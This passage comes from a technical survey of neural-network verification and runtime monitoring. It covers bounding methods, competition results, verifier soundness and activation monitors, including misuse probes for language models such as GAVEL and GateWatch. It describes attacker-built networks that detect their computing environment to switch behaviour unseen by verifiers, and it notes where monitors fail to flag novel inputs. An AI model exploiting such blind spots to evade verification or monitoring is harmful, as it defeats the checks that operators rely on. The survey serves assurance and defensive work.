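The toolkit also offers octagons, which add bounds on the sum and the difference of every pair of values. In two dimensions, these bounds cut the corners off a box and leave a shape with up to eight sides. In the example, an octagon can record that a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₂ − x₁ always add up to 0. ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) equals the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, and none of these exceeds 1, so y is at most 1, which proves the property. However, octagons need many more bounds than intervals do. A layer of 256 neurons has 512 interval bounds and 131,072 octagon bounds. Octagons also cannot express relations with other coefficients,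 such as the 2 in 2a + b = 0.

The leading verifiers use linear bounds, which allow any weights. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, describe how this works in DeepPoly, one of the most widely used methods. Each neuron gets a lower and an upper bound that are linear expressions in earlier neurons. The verifier then substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs are left. A ReLU neuron that is always on or always off is already linear. For one that can be either, the verifier draws a straight line above the bend. If z lies between −1 and 1, that line is (z + 1)/2, so the example gives

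y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which completes the proof. However, linear bounds can't always prove a property that is true. In the same network, h₁ can never exceed x₁, so h₁ − x₁ is at most 0. Intervals give an upper bound of 1, and the linear bound is (1 − x₁ − x₂)/2, which can be as large as 0.5.

### Splitting into cases

The remaining gap comes from the bend in the ReLU function, and splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the bend. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ − x₁ = −x₂, which is at most 0. If x₁ is smaller, then h₁ is 0 and h₁ − x₁ = −x₁, which is also at most 0. The same split proves the earlier property without octagons or sloping lines. When x₁ is at least x₂, h₂ is 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The other case is symmetric.

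A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving the range of x₁ is just enough here, since plain intervals then give y ≤ 1.5 in each half. Splitting inputs suits networks with few of them, but halving the range of each of the motorway network's 84 inputs would produce 2⁸⁴ boxes. Splitting on neurons has the same problem, because the number of activation patterns grows just as fast. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In practice, the running time depends largely on how many cases the verifier can skip.

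Mixed-integer programming leaves the splitting to a general-purpose optimiser. Each neuron gets an unknown d, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If z lies between −1 and 1, four inequalities describe h = ReLU(z) exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ d, h ≤ z + 1 − d

When d = 1, the inequalities require h to be at least z and at most z, so h equals z, and when d = 0 they make h equal 0 in the same way. The constants in the inequalities come from the bounds on z, so the toolkit computes intervals or octagons before it calls the exact solver. If the bounds show that a neuron is always on or always off, that neuron needs no d.

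Cheng and colleagues verified the motorway networks this way. Finding the largest leftward velocity took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network, which apparently had four layers of ten neurons, and 3.7 hours for one with 50 neurons per layer. Width was not the only factor, as the network with 20 neurons per layer took 549 seconds and the one with 25 took 28. For the largest network, with 60 per layer, the solver timed out before finding the maximum. It did prove in about three hours that the leftward velocity can never exceed 3 metres per second, because checking a given limit is easier than finding the exact maximum. This guarantee is weak, since a car moving sideways at that speed crosses a motorway lane in little more than a second.

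Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logic with arithmetic. The solver uses a true-or-false variable to represent whether each neuron is on or off. It sets these variables one at a time, while another component checks whether the arithmetic still permits a counterexample. When a combination is impossible, the solver records a rule that excludes it from the rest of the search.

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces such a search on a network with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs. The verifier tries to prove that output y₀ always exceeds output y₁. The initial bounds guarantee only that y₀ − y₁ is at least −0.1663. Linear programming improves this to −0.0942 and shows that one neuron is always on, so it needs no split. The verifier then splits on another neuron. With that neuron off, the difference is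 at least 0.0001, which proves the property for that case. With it on, the bound is still −0.0941, so the verifier splits again.

Branch-and-bound follows the same pattern. It bounds the output, stops if the bound is good enough, and otherwise splits the problem and bounds each part. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), its main advantage is that part or all of the work can run on a graphics processor. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, also tunes the slopes of its linear bounds and takes each split into account when computing them.

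### Proof, counterexample or no answer

A proof goes into the safety case together with the exact network, input set and risk property it covers. If the engineers retrain the network, they need a new proof.

If the verifier returns a counterexample, the engineer should first run it through the original network. A verifier that works on a simplified network can produce a spurious counterexample, which the original network handles correctly. Elboher and colleagues describe the usual remedy: make the simplified network more precise and run the verifier again.

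A verifier can also find a counterexample that the network does get wrong but that could never occur in operation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems on small networks that classify sentences. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The input set is the smallest box around the lists for several rewordings of one sentence, and the network must put everything in the box in the same class. The best verifiers found counterexamples for 662 of 1,080 boxes, but most points in such a box probably don't correspond to any sentence, so these failures may never occur in use. If the cruise-control network fails only when eight cars occupy the same place, the engineer can exclude that arrangement with another input constraint, although each added constraint reduces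 the set of inputs the proof covers.

If the counterexample is realistic, engineers can add similar cases to the training data or put a safeguard on the network's output. For the cruise control, a line of ordinary code could reject any empty slot. That would make the output safe, but a network that chooses empty slots has probably learned something wrong, and the engineers should still find out what.

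If a verifier gives no answer, that is not evidence for or against the network. Engineers can allow more time, divide the input set, try to prove a weaker limit, or train the network so that proofs become easier. The last option lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a network trained this way that classifies 83.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with about 94 per cent for the standard network that Tang and colleagues started from. For 66.0 per cent of the test photographs, a verifier could prove that the specially trained network's answer stays correct when every colour value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. Even with this training, proofs can be slow to find. Across six such networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after 1,000 seconds each.

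### How far verifiers scale

The competition gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the questions, or 94 per cent. Its results on seven of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

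| Task of the network | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft which way to turn (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classify photographs with a small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognise traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classify photographs into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
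| Classify photographs into 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classify photographs with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has become much faster for the aircraft networks, each of which has 300 neurons and five inputs. When researchers first verified them, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools can now answer all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

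A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has a perfect score, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. The transformer is much smaller, and its benchmark leaves out every question that a basic linear-bound method could easily prove. The overall figure of 94 per cent therefore depends on how people chose the questions, and is not a reliable estimate for a new product. The most sobering result for carmakers is on traffic signs, where no tool proved any of the 45 robustness properties and the winner found counterexamples to 36.

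Splitting accounts for much of the success. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, produced 544 proofs. The winner produced 1,982, though it also had a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 questions with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

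New abstract interpreters, which compute bounds such as intervals and linear expressions, have also raised the size limit. Neuton, the 2025 system of Singh and colleagues, turns a short description of a bounding method into code for a graphics processor, so researchers can try new methods without programming each one by hand. One such method, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 test networks and at least as fast on half of them. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) presents Neuton's successor, Scepter. Much of the work in computing bounds depends only on how a network's layers are connected, and Scepter does that part once, in advance. It completed DeepPoly on a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons, while the largest network that any competing implementation completed had about 968,000. The speed also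 helps with splitting, where the verifier analyses the same network repeatedly. With 25 seconds per question, Scepter proved 68 properties on which the same procedure timed out with an older tool. However, completing an analysis of a huge network only means that the program has produced bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything useful.

### Can the verifier be wrong?

A verifier is a complicated program and can give wrong answers. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong, including the winner, which gave one. Some of these mistakes are easy to catch. For example, most of the 955 wrong answers from a tool called Agate probably came from a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples, and running a garbled counterexample through the network reveals the error. A false proof is much more dangerous because it provides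 no counterexample to check.

False proofs can also go undetected under the scoring rules. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the winner reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its result may reflect a real advance or a bug, and the benchmark provides little evidence for deciding which, because its makers had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples.

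Researchers therefore build tests with known answers. One benchmark turns 100 random logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks. The verifier SuperSimple got 14 of these wrong. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trains networks to fail at chosen points but behave well almost everywhere around them, so that an ordinary search misses the failures. It contains 206 of these counterexamples in 26 networks. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases has a bug, but passing every test doesn't show that a verifier is free of bugs.

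Because of rounding, a proof may not hold for the deployed network even when the verifier has no bugs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change a result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers prove properties of an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results and may even change its order of operations from run to run. They built networks that detect such features of the computing environment and switch to different behaviour, which every verifier they tested missed.

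An attacker built these networks, and an honestly trained network is very unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. Someone who takes a network from an outside supplier has more reason to worry. Small rounding differences, however, matter to everyone when a property holds only narrowly. The competition's adaptive-cruise-control benchmark has 50 questions. The winner reported 34 proofs, and two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each. Since 34 + 17 = 51, at least one question received both answers, yet the organisers penalised nobody. This is probably because of a rule for borderline cases, under which a counterexample whose output reaches the forbidden region only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a proof. Engineers can avoid such disputes by proving a slightly stricter property than they need.

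Verifying the program code, including rounding, would be more direct, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that general software verifiers do not work well on large networks.

The best protection against bugs in the verifier is a proof certificate that a separate program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual form, a tree that repeats the verifier's splits, with a list of numbers at the end of each branch. The checker uses these numbers to combine the inequalities into a contradiction. In the small network, the branch where x₁ is at least x₂ has y = x₁ − x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. The checker only has to add these to get y ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption that y exceeds 1.5. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) likewise argues that if every step of a proof in pure logic names the earlier steps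 it relies on, the checker does no searching and is small enough for people to verify.

Certificates are still rare. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) count only a handful of verifiers that produce them, mostly in their own formats. PICID writes its proofs in a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent checker accepted the vast majority. The main obstacle is proof size, since the tree grows with every split. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller, merged network, with a second proof that this network covers everything the original can do, but they had not yet implemented the idea. The competition does not require certificates, although its organisers name them as a long-term goal. A certificate for the ideal network does not solve the rounding problem.

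### The specification problem

Rules for the cruise-control and motorway networks are fairly easy to write because the inputs are positions, speeds and similar quantities. The proof takes these inputs as given and does not check whether the camera reported them correctly. If the camera reports eight vehicles when there are nine, the proof still holds, but it does not account for the ninth.

Undesired behaviour is much harder to specify for networks that take images as input. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a steering network never suggests a sharp left when the road bends right. The output condition is a single inequality, but the input condition would need constraints on pixel values that admit every image of a right-hand bend, in sun, rain and darkness, and exclude all other images. Nobody knows how to write these constraints, and anyone who did could use them to recognise bends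 without a neural network. The 2017 motorway study calls this an implicit specification, meaning that the network's intended behaviour is defined partly by the traffic rules and partly by the training data, where nobody has stated it explicitly.

Most proofs about images therefore start from a known picture. The input set contains every picture that differs from it by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the property is that the network's answer stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and a change of 1/255, this set contains up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, which all look identical to a person. Another benchmark in the competition covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. These proofs show that an attacker cannot change the network's answer by making tiny changes to those particular pictures. They give almost no assurance about new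 photographs, and if the network was wrong about the original picture, they show only that it gives the same wrong answer for every picture in the set.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what verifiers prove "properties" rather than "specifications". The competition has started to write these properties in a more expressive language, which can describe, for example, how a network's answers to two related inputs should compare. A new benchmark tests whether the aircraft networks respond in a consistent direction when an input changes, and the best tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties. The new language still describes inputs as numbers, so it does not help with the bend in the road.

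One way around the problem is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark, a generator draws a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers, one of which is the distance to that vehicle, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The condition "the vehicle is about this far away" then becomes a range for one input. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 questions, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. Such a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and a real camera will produce others. Engineers can also train a small extra network to recognise a condition such as a right-hand bend, or use activation patterns to describe the inputs, but the proof then depends on how accurate that learned description is.

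## Building a runtime monitor from the training data

A runtime monitor compares the network's internal values for each new image with a record of those produced by the training data, so it doesn't need a formal description of a right-hand bend. If the new values don't fit the record, the network's decision has no precedent in the training data, and the monitor raises an alarm.

Engineers build the monitor after training and leave the network itself unchanged:

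1. Choose a layer near the output.
2. Run the training data through the finished network again and keep the inputs that it classifies correctly.
3. For each class, record the values that these inputs produce in the chosen layer.
4. Enclose each class's values in an abstraction, such as a box.
5. In operation, let the network classify the new input, read the values in the same layer, and raise an alarm if they fall outside the set for the predicted class.

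The monitor compares the new input's internal values only with those of training examples from the predicted class. If the network classifies an input as a car but the internal values are typical of pedestrians, the monitor raises an alarm, even though similar values occurred in training.

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) bases the choice of layer on the explicit assumption that layers near the output contain high-level information, with values that are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. Early layers mostly respond to features such as edges and patches of colour, which a lorry and a house may share.

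### On-off patterns

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) record only the activation pattern of each training image. In their example, a network classifies a scooter as a car, and the monitor raises an alarm because the scooter's pattern is not among those recorded for cars.

Requiring an exact match would be very strict. A layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them, so an ordinary new image may well produce a new pattern. Cheng and colleagues therefore enlarge each class's set by a Hamming radius, γ, which engineers choose using validation data. With a radius of 1, a pattern still counts as seen if it differs from a recorded one in a single bit.

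Suppose a layer has three neurons and the recorded pattern is 001. Allowing either value for the first bit adds 101, doing the same for the second bit adds 011, and for the third adds 000. The enlarged set is therefore 001, 101, 011 and 000. Repeating the step for each of these patterns gives a radius of 2, and the set then contains every pattern except 110, so the monitor would hardly ever raise an alarm.

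Listing all the patterns in the enlarged sets would take a lot of memory. With 40 neurons and a radius of 2, each recorded pattern has 820 others within that distance. The monitor therefore stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes/no questions about one bit at a time, in which paths that continue in the same way share the rest of the chart. For the set with radius 1, the first question is whether the first bit is 1. If it is, the other two bits must be 01; otherwise, they can be anything except 10. Checking a pattern takes at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the diagram contains, so enlarging the set does not slow down the check.

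The diagram can become too big, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. In wider layers they watch only the neurons that matter most for the class. They calculate the derivative of the class's score with respect to each neuron's output, and keep the neurons for which it is large, whether positive or negative. For the last hidden layer, this derivative is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class. In a traffic-sign network, they built the monitor only for the stop sign and watched a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The other neurons could take any value without causing an alarm.

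On-off patterns also ignore how strongly a neuron responds. If a neuron never exceeded 2 in training and now outputs 50, the pattern only shows that it is on. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues mentions an extension that gives each neuron two bits, which divide its range into four intervals. However, the Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart the intervals are. If they are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in order, the neighbours 01 and 10 differ in both bits, while 00 and 10, which are not neighbours, differ in only one.

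### Boxes

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron. Henzinger and colleagues explain it with a small network that has two neurons in the watched layer. Nine training inputs from two classes, here called A and B, produce these values:

| Class | Values of the two neurons | Range of the first | Range of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.3 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
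| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

Suppose the network assigns three new inputs to class A. The monitor accepts the one with values (0.45, 0.5). It raises an alarm for (0.2, 0.4), which lies outside both boxes, and for (0.02, 0.3), which lies in the box for class B. An on-off monitor would accept all three, because both neurons are on each time and class A contains the pattern 11.

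In other cases the on-off monitor is stricter. If training produced only the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) for two neurons, they were never on together. An on-off monitor with a radius of 0 would therefore flag (1, 1), but a box monitor would accept it, because the smallest box around the two points contains it. The box ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other, which also makes interval bounds loose in verification.

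Henzinger and colleagues reduce this problem by first dividing each class's values into groups of nearby points with k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. They add groups until another one brings little improvement, then draw one box around each group. The monitor accepts an input if its values lie in any of the boxes for the predicted class.

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, measure how much empty space clustering removes. Their example has three points on the left, (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 1.0), and two at the lower right, (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 horizontally and from 0.2 to 1.0 vertically. Clustering separates the left points from the right ones and replaces the large box with two narrow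 ones. They divide the large box into 5 × 5 equal cells and define the clustering coverage as the fraction of cells that the small boxes touch, which is (4 + 3)/25 = 0.28. In this case the coverage overstates the space the small boxes occupy, which is an eighth of the large box's area, because a cell counts even if a box covers only part of it.

More clusters are not always better. If every cluster contains a single input, each box shrinks to a point and the monitor accepts only exact copies of the training values.

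Engineers can also monitor several layers. Henzinger and colleagues build a separate monitor for each layer and accept an input only if all the monitors accept it. They keep the layers separate because clustering works poorly on very long lists of values, although joining the layers' values into one list would preserve relations between layers. In their tests on handwritten digits, monitoring more layers produced more alarms, and most of the additional alarms were correct.

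Box monitors run quickly. On a laptop, one watching four layers checked 10,000 digits in 2 seconds, while a monitor using on-off patterns in a single layer of 40 neurons took 17. Henzinger and colleagues also report that building the box monitor from 60,000 training images took 8 seconds, against 48 for the pattern monitor. But their more detailed figures list 7.6 seconds for creating the boxes and another 158.8 for clustering, so the 8 seconds seem to leave out the clustering. With clustering included, the box monitor took longer to build than the pattern monitor. The box monitor did scale better to larger layers. For a layer of 84 neurons, well below the limit of 200, the pattern monitor ran out of memory on a machine with 8 gigabytes.

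They also tried octagons, which fit the values more tightly than boxes. Boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar inputs than octagons in one layer, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds rather than 121. Because the boxes covered three more layers, this doesn't show that boxes are better than octagons on the same layer. But engineers with computing time to spare should probably monitor more layers before they try more complicated shapes.

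### What an alarm proves

Pattern and box monitors guarantee that the set for each class contains every value recorded for that class. The monitor raises an alarm when a value falls outside the set, so an alarm always means that the value was not recorded. Cheng and colleagues call such an alarm "always genuine". The guarantee does not depend on how often different inputs occur, so they expect the monitor to be easier to certify than a statistical detector, whose error rates may change when inputs in operation differ from the test set.

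For a pattern monitor with radius γ, an alarm means that the new input's pattern differs in more than γ bits from the pattern of every correctly classified training image of the predicted class. This remains true if the monitor watches only some of the neurons, because the full patterns differ in at least as many bits as the watched parts do. For a box monitor, an alarm means that the new values lie outside every box of the predicted class, and therefore differ from every list of values recorded for that class.

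A monitor can raise an alarm when the network's decision is correct. Cheng and colleagues tested a digit network that misclassified 1.19 per cent of its validation images. With a radius of 0, the monitor flagged 7.66 per cent of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.7 per cent of those. Out of 10,000 images, that makes 766 alarms, 684 of them on correct decisions. The other 82 were on misclassified images, about two thirds of the network's 119 errors.

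The remaining 37 errors raised no alarm, so the absence of an alarm does not prove a decision right either. In each case, the network produced a pattern that it had also produced for a correctly classified training image. Two very different images can produce the same 40 bits. With a larger radius or a box, the absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because the set also contains values that nobody recorded, such as 101 in the three-neuron example.

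Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger statement for what they call a converged abstraction, meaning one that no further input of a known class would enlarge. With such an abstraction, an alarm proves that the input does not belong to the predicted class, because by definition a correctly classified input cannot fall outside the abstraction. But nobody can check whether an abstraction has converged without seeing every input that might occur. They simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the record. The false alarms on those images necessarily disappeared, because the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build it.

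Each side of a tight box passes through a training value, so a tiny rounding difference on another computer could push a training image outside the box. The version in the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues extends every range by a small buffer, which also allows for these rounding differences.

### Later designs

A plain box monitor raises an alarm as soon as one neuron leaves its range, and a single unusual training image can widen that range considerably. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues avoid both problems in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. For each class and neuron, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training values, and treat values between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ as normal. For a new input, the monitor counts the neurons with normal values and raises an alarm if there are too few.

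The votes are necessary because the ranges are narrow. If a neuron's values follow a normal distribution, about 5 per cent of them fall outside its range. In a layer of 40 independent neurons, ordinary inputs would average two violations each, and 87 per cent would have at least one.

The values of real neurons fit the bell curve only roughly. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation. It guarantees only that at least 75 per cent of the values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and 89 per cent within three.

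Hashemi and colleagues' monitor mostly detected at least as many unfamiliar inputs as the box monitor at similar false-alarm rates. They also tested the assumption about layers. In an eight-layer digit network, monitoring only the fifth layer detected 44.6 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs, and monitoring only the eighth detected 73.5 per cent. Monitoring layers five to eight together detected 80.0 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rose from 6.4 per cent for the eighth layer alone to 9.8 per cent. Both methods sometimes had low detection rates and high false-alarm rates, which Hashemi and colleagues consider a problem for industrial use.

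The Gaussian monitor does not provide the containment guarantee. Some training values lie outside its ranges, so even a training image can raise an alarm if enough of its neurons have values outside their ranges. In later work from the same group, *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) applies runtime monitoring to object detectors, and *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the Gaussian approach with the box monitor.

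Wu and colleagues also use boxes, but for each class they draw one set around the values of correctly classified training inputs and another around the values of inputs that the network wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor accepts a new input if its values lie only in a "correct" box, reports uncertainty if they lie in boxes of both kinds, and rejects it otherwise.

In one example, four inputs correctly assigned to class 1 produce the hidden values (0.08, 0.06), (0.18, 0.16), (0.7, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7). Two inputs of class 2 that the network mistakes for class 1 produce (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38). A single box around the four correct inputs would contain both mistakes, so the monitor would be uncertain about similar inputs. With a separate box around each of two clusters, the mistakes fall between the boxes and the monitor rejects them. It also rejects a new input with the values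 (0.58, 0.56), which the single box would have accepted.

Frequent uncertainty is therefore a sign that the boxes are too coarse or that the network does not separate the classes well. In tests with digits as known inputs and clothing as unknown ones, uncertainty was rare or disappeared with finer clustering. The monitors raised few false alarms, but they missed many unknown inputs until Wu and colleagues made the boxes smaller.

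On-off patterns have become practical for much larger networks, mainly because graphics processors can compare bits very quickly. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, store every training pattern instead of using decision diagrams. Their monitor compares a new image's pattern with every stored pattern and takes the smallest number of differing bits as the distance. It raises an alarm if this distance exceeds a threshold.

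Olber and colleagues also found a way to use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Such a layer may have 512 channels of 28 × 28 values each, or about 401,000 values. They keep only the largest value in each channel and turn it into a 1 if it exceeds a chosen percentile and a 0 otherwise. This leaves 512 bits per image, so the patterns of 50,000 training images take up only about 3 megabytes per layer. The final decision can be a vote across several layers.

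Comparing a new image with the whole training set took 8 milliseconds per image for the network VGG-16, including the time to run the network itself. In a single layer, the containment guarantee still holds, so an alarm proves that no stored pattern lies within the threshold distance. With a majority vote, an alarm proves this for most of the watched layers. But Olber and colleagues choose the layers, percentiles and thresholds using unfamiliar example images, so the alarm rate depends on which examples they use.

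### Detectors from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have developed other detectors for the same task, and they usually start from a score instead of a set. One of the best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a list of neuron values v lies from the mean μ of a class:

d² = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together. Take two neurons with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, and the point (2, −2) about 8.9. A single box that reaches from −2 to 2 for both neurons would accept both points, even though the second is extremely unusual.

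The detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) finds the class closest to the input, then changes the input slightly to bring it closer to that class. It then measures the distance again and combines the distances from several layers in a weighted score.

Including correlations increases the number of quantities to estimate. A layer of 512 neurons has 131,328 different variances and covariances, and Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc object in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* that the method estimates them from too few observations. The Mahalanobis detector can also be slow, taking 217 milliseconds per image in Olber and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16.

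Temperature scaling works on the output instead. In the digit experiment, it divided the raw scores by 3, which helped to filter out clothing. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), adds a second step, changing every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the leading class's score, the opposite of what an attacker would do. Familiar images tend to gain more confidence from this than unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. ODIN needs no record of the training data and took 10 milliseconds per image in the same comparison.

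Both methods raise an alarm when a score falls below a threshold. If engineers set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs, it rejects the other 5 per cent, which may include training images. An alarm then means that the score was unusually low, which may be a good reason for suspicion but does not prove that the values are new. This may not matter to engineers who want to catch as many unfamiliar inputs as possible, but it matters more in a safety case, where someone has to state exactly what an alarm establishes.

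### Language models

Recent activation monitors for language models mostly have a different purpose, often to detect a particular kind of misuse. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes new internal values for each one. Operators can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these values to detect the misuse. Google and Anthropic have both explored such probes for user-facing systems.

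In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) combine a trained classifier with rules that people can read. They define 23 elements of behaviour, such as making a threat or asking somebody to click on something. For each element, they collect a few hundred example sentences and instruct the language model to revise them while thinking about the element. They record the model's internal values during this task and train a classifier to recognise the elements from those values. The phishing rule, for example, applies if the model is creating content and the conversation also contains a request to click, a request to provide something, or personal information. Operators can change the rules without retraining anything.

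GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, took per token. It raised false alarms in at most 2 per cent of harmless conversations on topics close to the nine kinds of misuse tested. On two collections of everyday conversations, the rates were 8.8 and 0.8 per cent. The 2 per cent figure may be too low, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations. Monitoring the internal values had a clear advantage when Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful content with harmless chatter. GPT-4, which read only the text, detected 12 per cent of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL detected more than 85 per cent in every category.

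*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) also uses on-off values, but for the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that translates a model's internal values into a much larger set of features, many of which people can interpret. Only a few features are active for any one token. GateWatch records whether a feature is active at the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. It searches for a short logical rule that separates labelled examples, such as "the first or the second feature is active, and the third is not".

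The rules for 24 tasks used 3.8 features on average and were right 80.5 per cent of the time, nearly as often as classifiers with access to about 16,000 features. Running 1,000 of these monitors at once slowed the language model, Gemma-2-9B, by only 2 to 3 per cent.

Neither system offers the containment guarantee, because both learn from labelled examples and can misclassify even those. GAVEL raises an alarm when the internal values resemble known misuse, whereas a box monitor raises one when they resemble nothing on record. GAVEL may therefore not flag a conversation that produces entirely new internal values.

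The guarantee holds for any type of network, and Cheng and colleagues note in their tutorial that the underlying concepts also apply to transformers. If engineers record a transformer's internal values and enclose all of them in a set, any input that produces values outside the set is certain to be new. They would have to decide which set to check, because a language model has many thousands of possible next tokens, and a separate record for each would often contain few examples.

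The bigger obstacle is the number of values a layer produces. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that extracts rules from neuron activations and can use them as monitors. It includes a test on a model that processes both images and text, where one layer produced 263,168 values per input. Suppose engineers recorded 60,000 inputs and drew a single box around them, with one range for each value. For any one value, the chance that a new input from the same conditions sets a new minimum or maximum is at most 2 in 60,001. Across all 263,168 values, an ordinary input would fall outside at most about nine ranges on average. For a layer of 40 neurons and 6,000 recorded digits per class, that average would be at most about 0.013.

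A plain box monitor on such a layer could therefore raise an alarm for most ordinary inputs. Each alarm would correctly show that the values were new, but operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Monitoring only 40 well-chosen values would reduce the expected number of violations to about 0.001, but the monitor would miss anything unusual in the other 263,128.

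## Proofs that hold as long as the monitor raises no alarm

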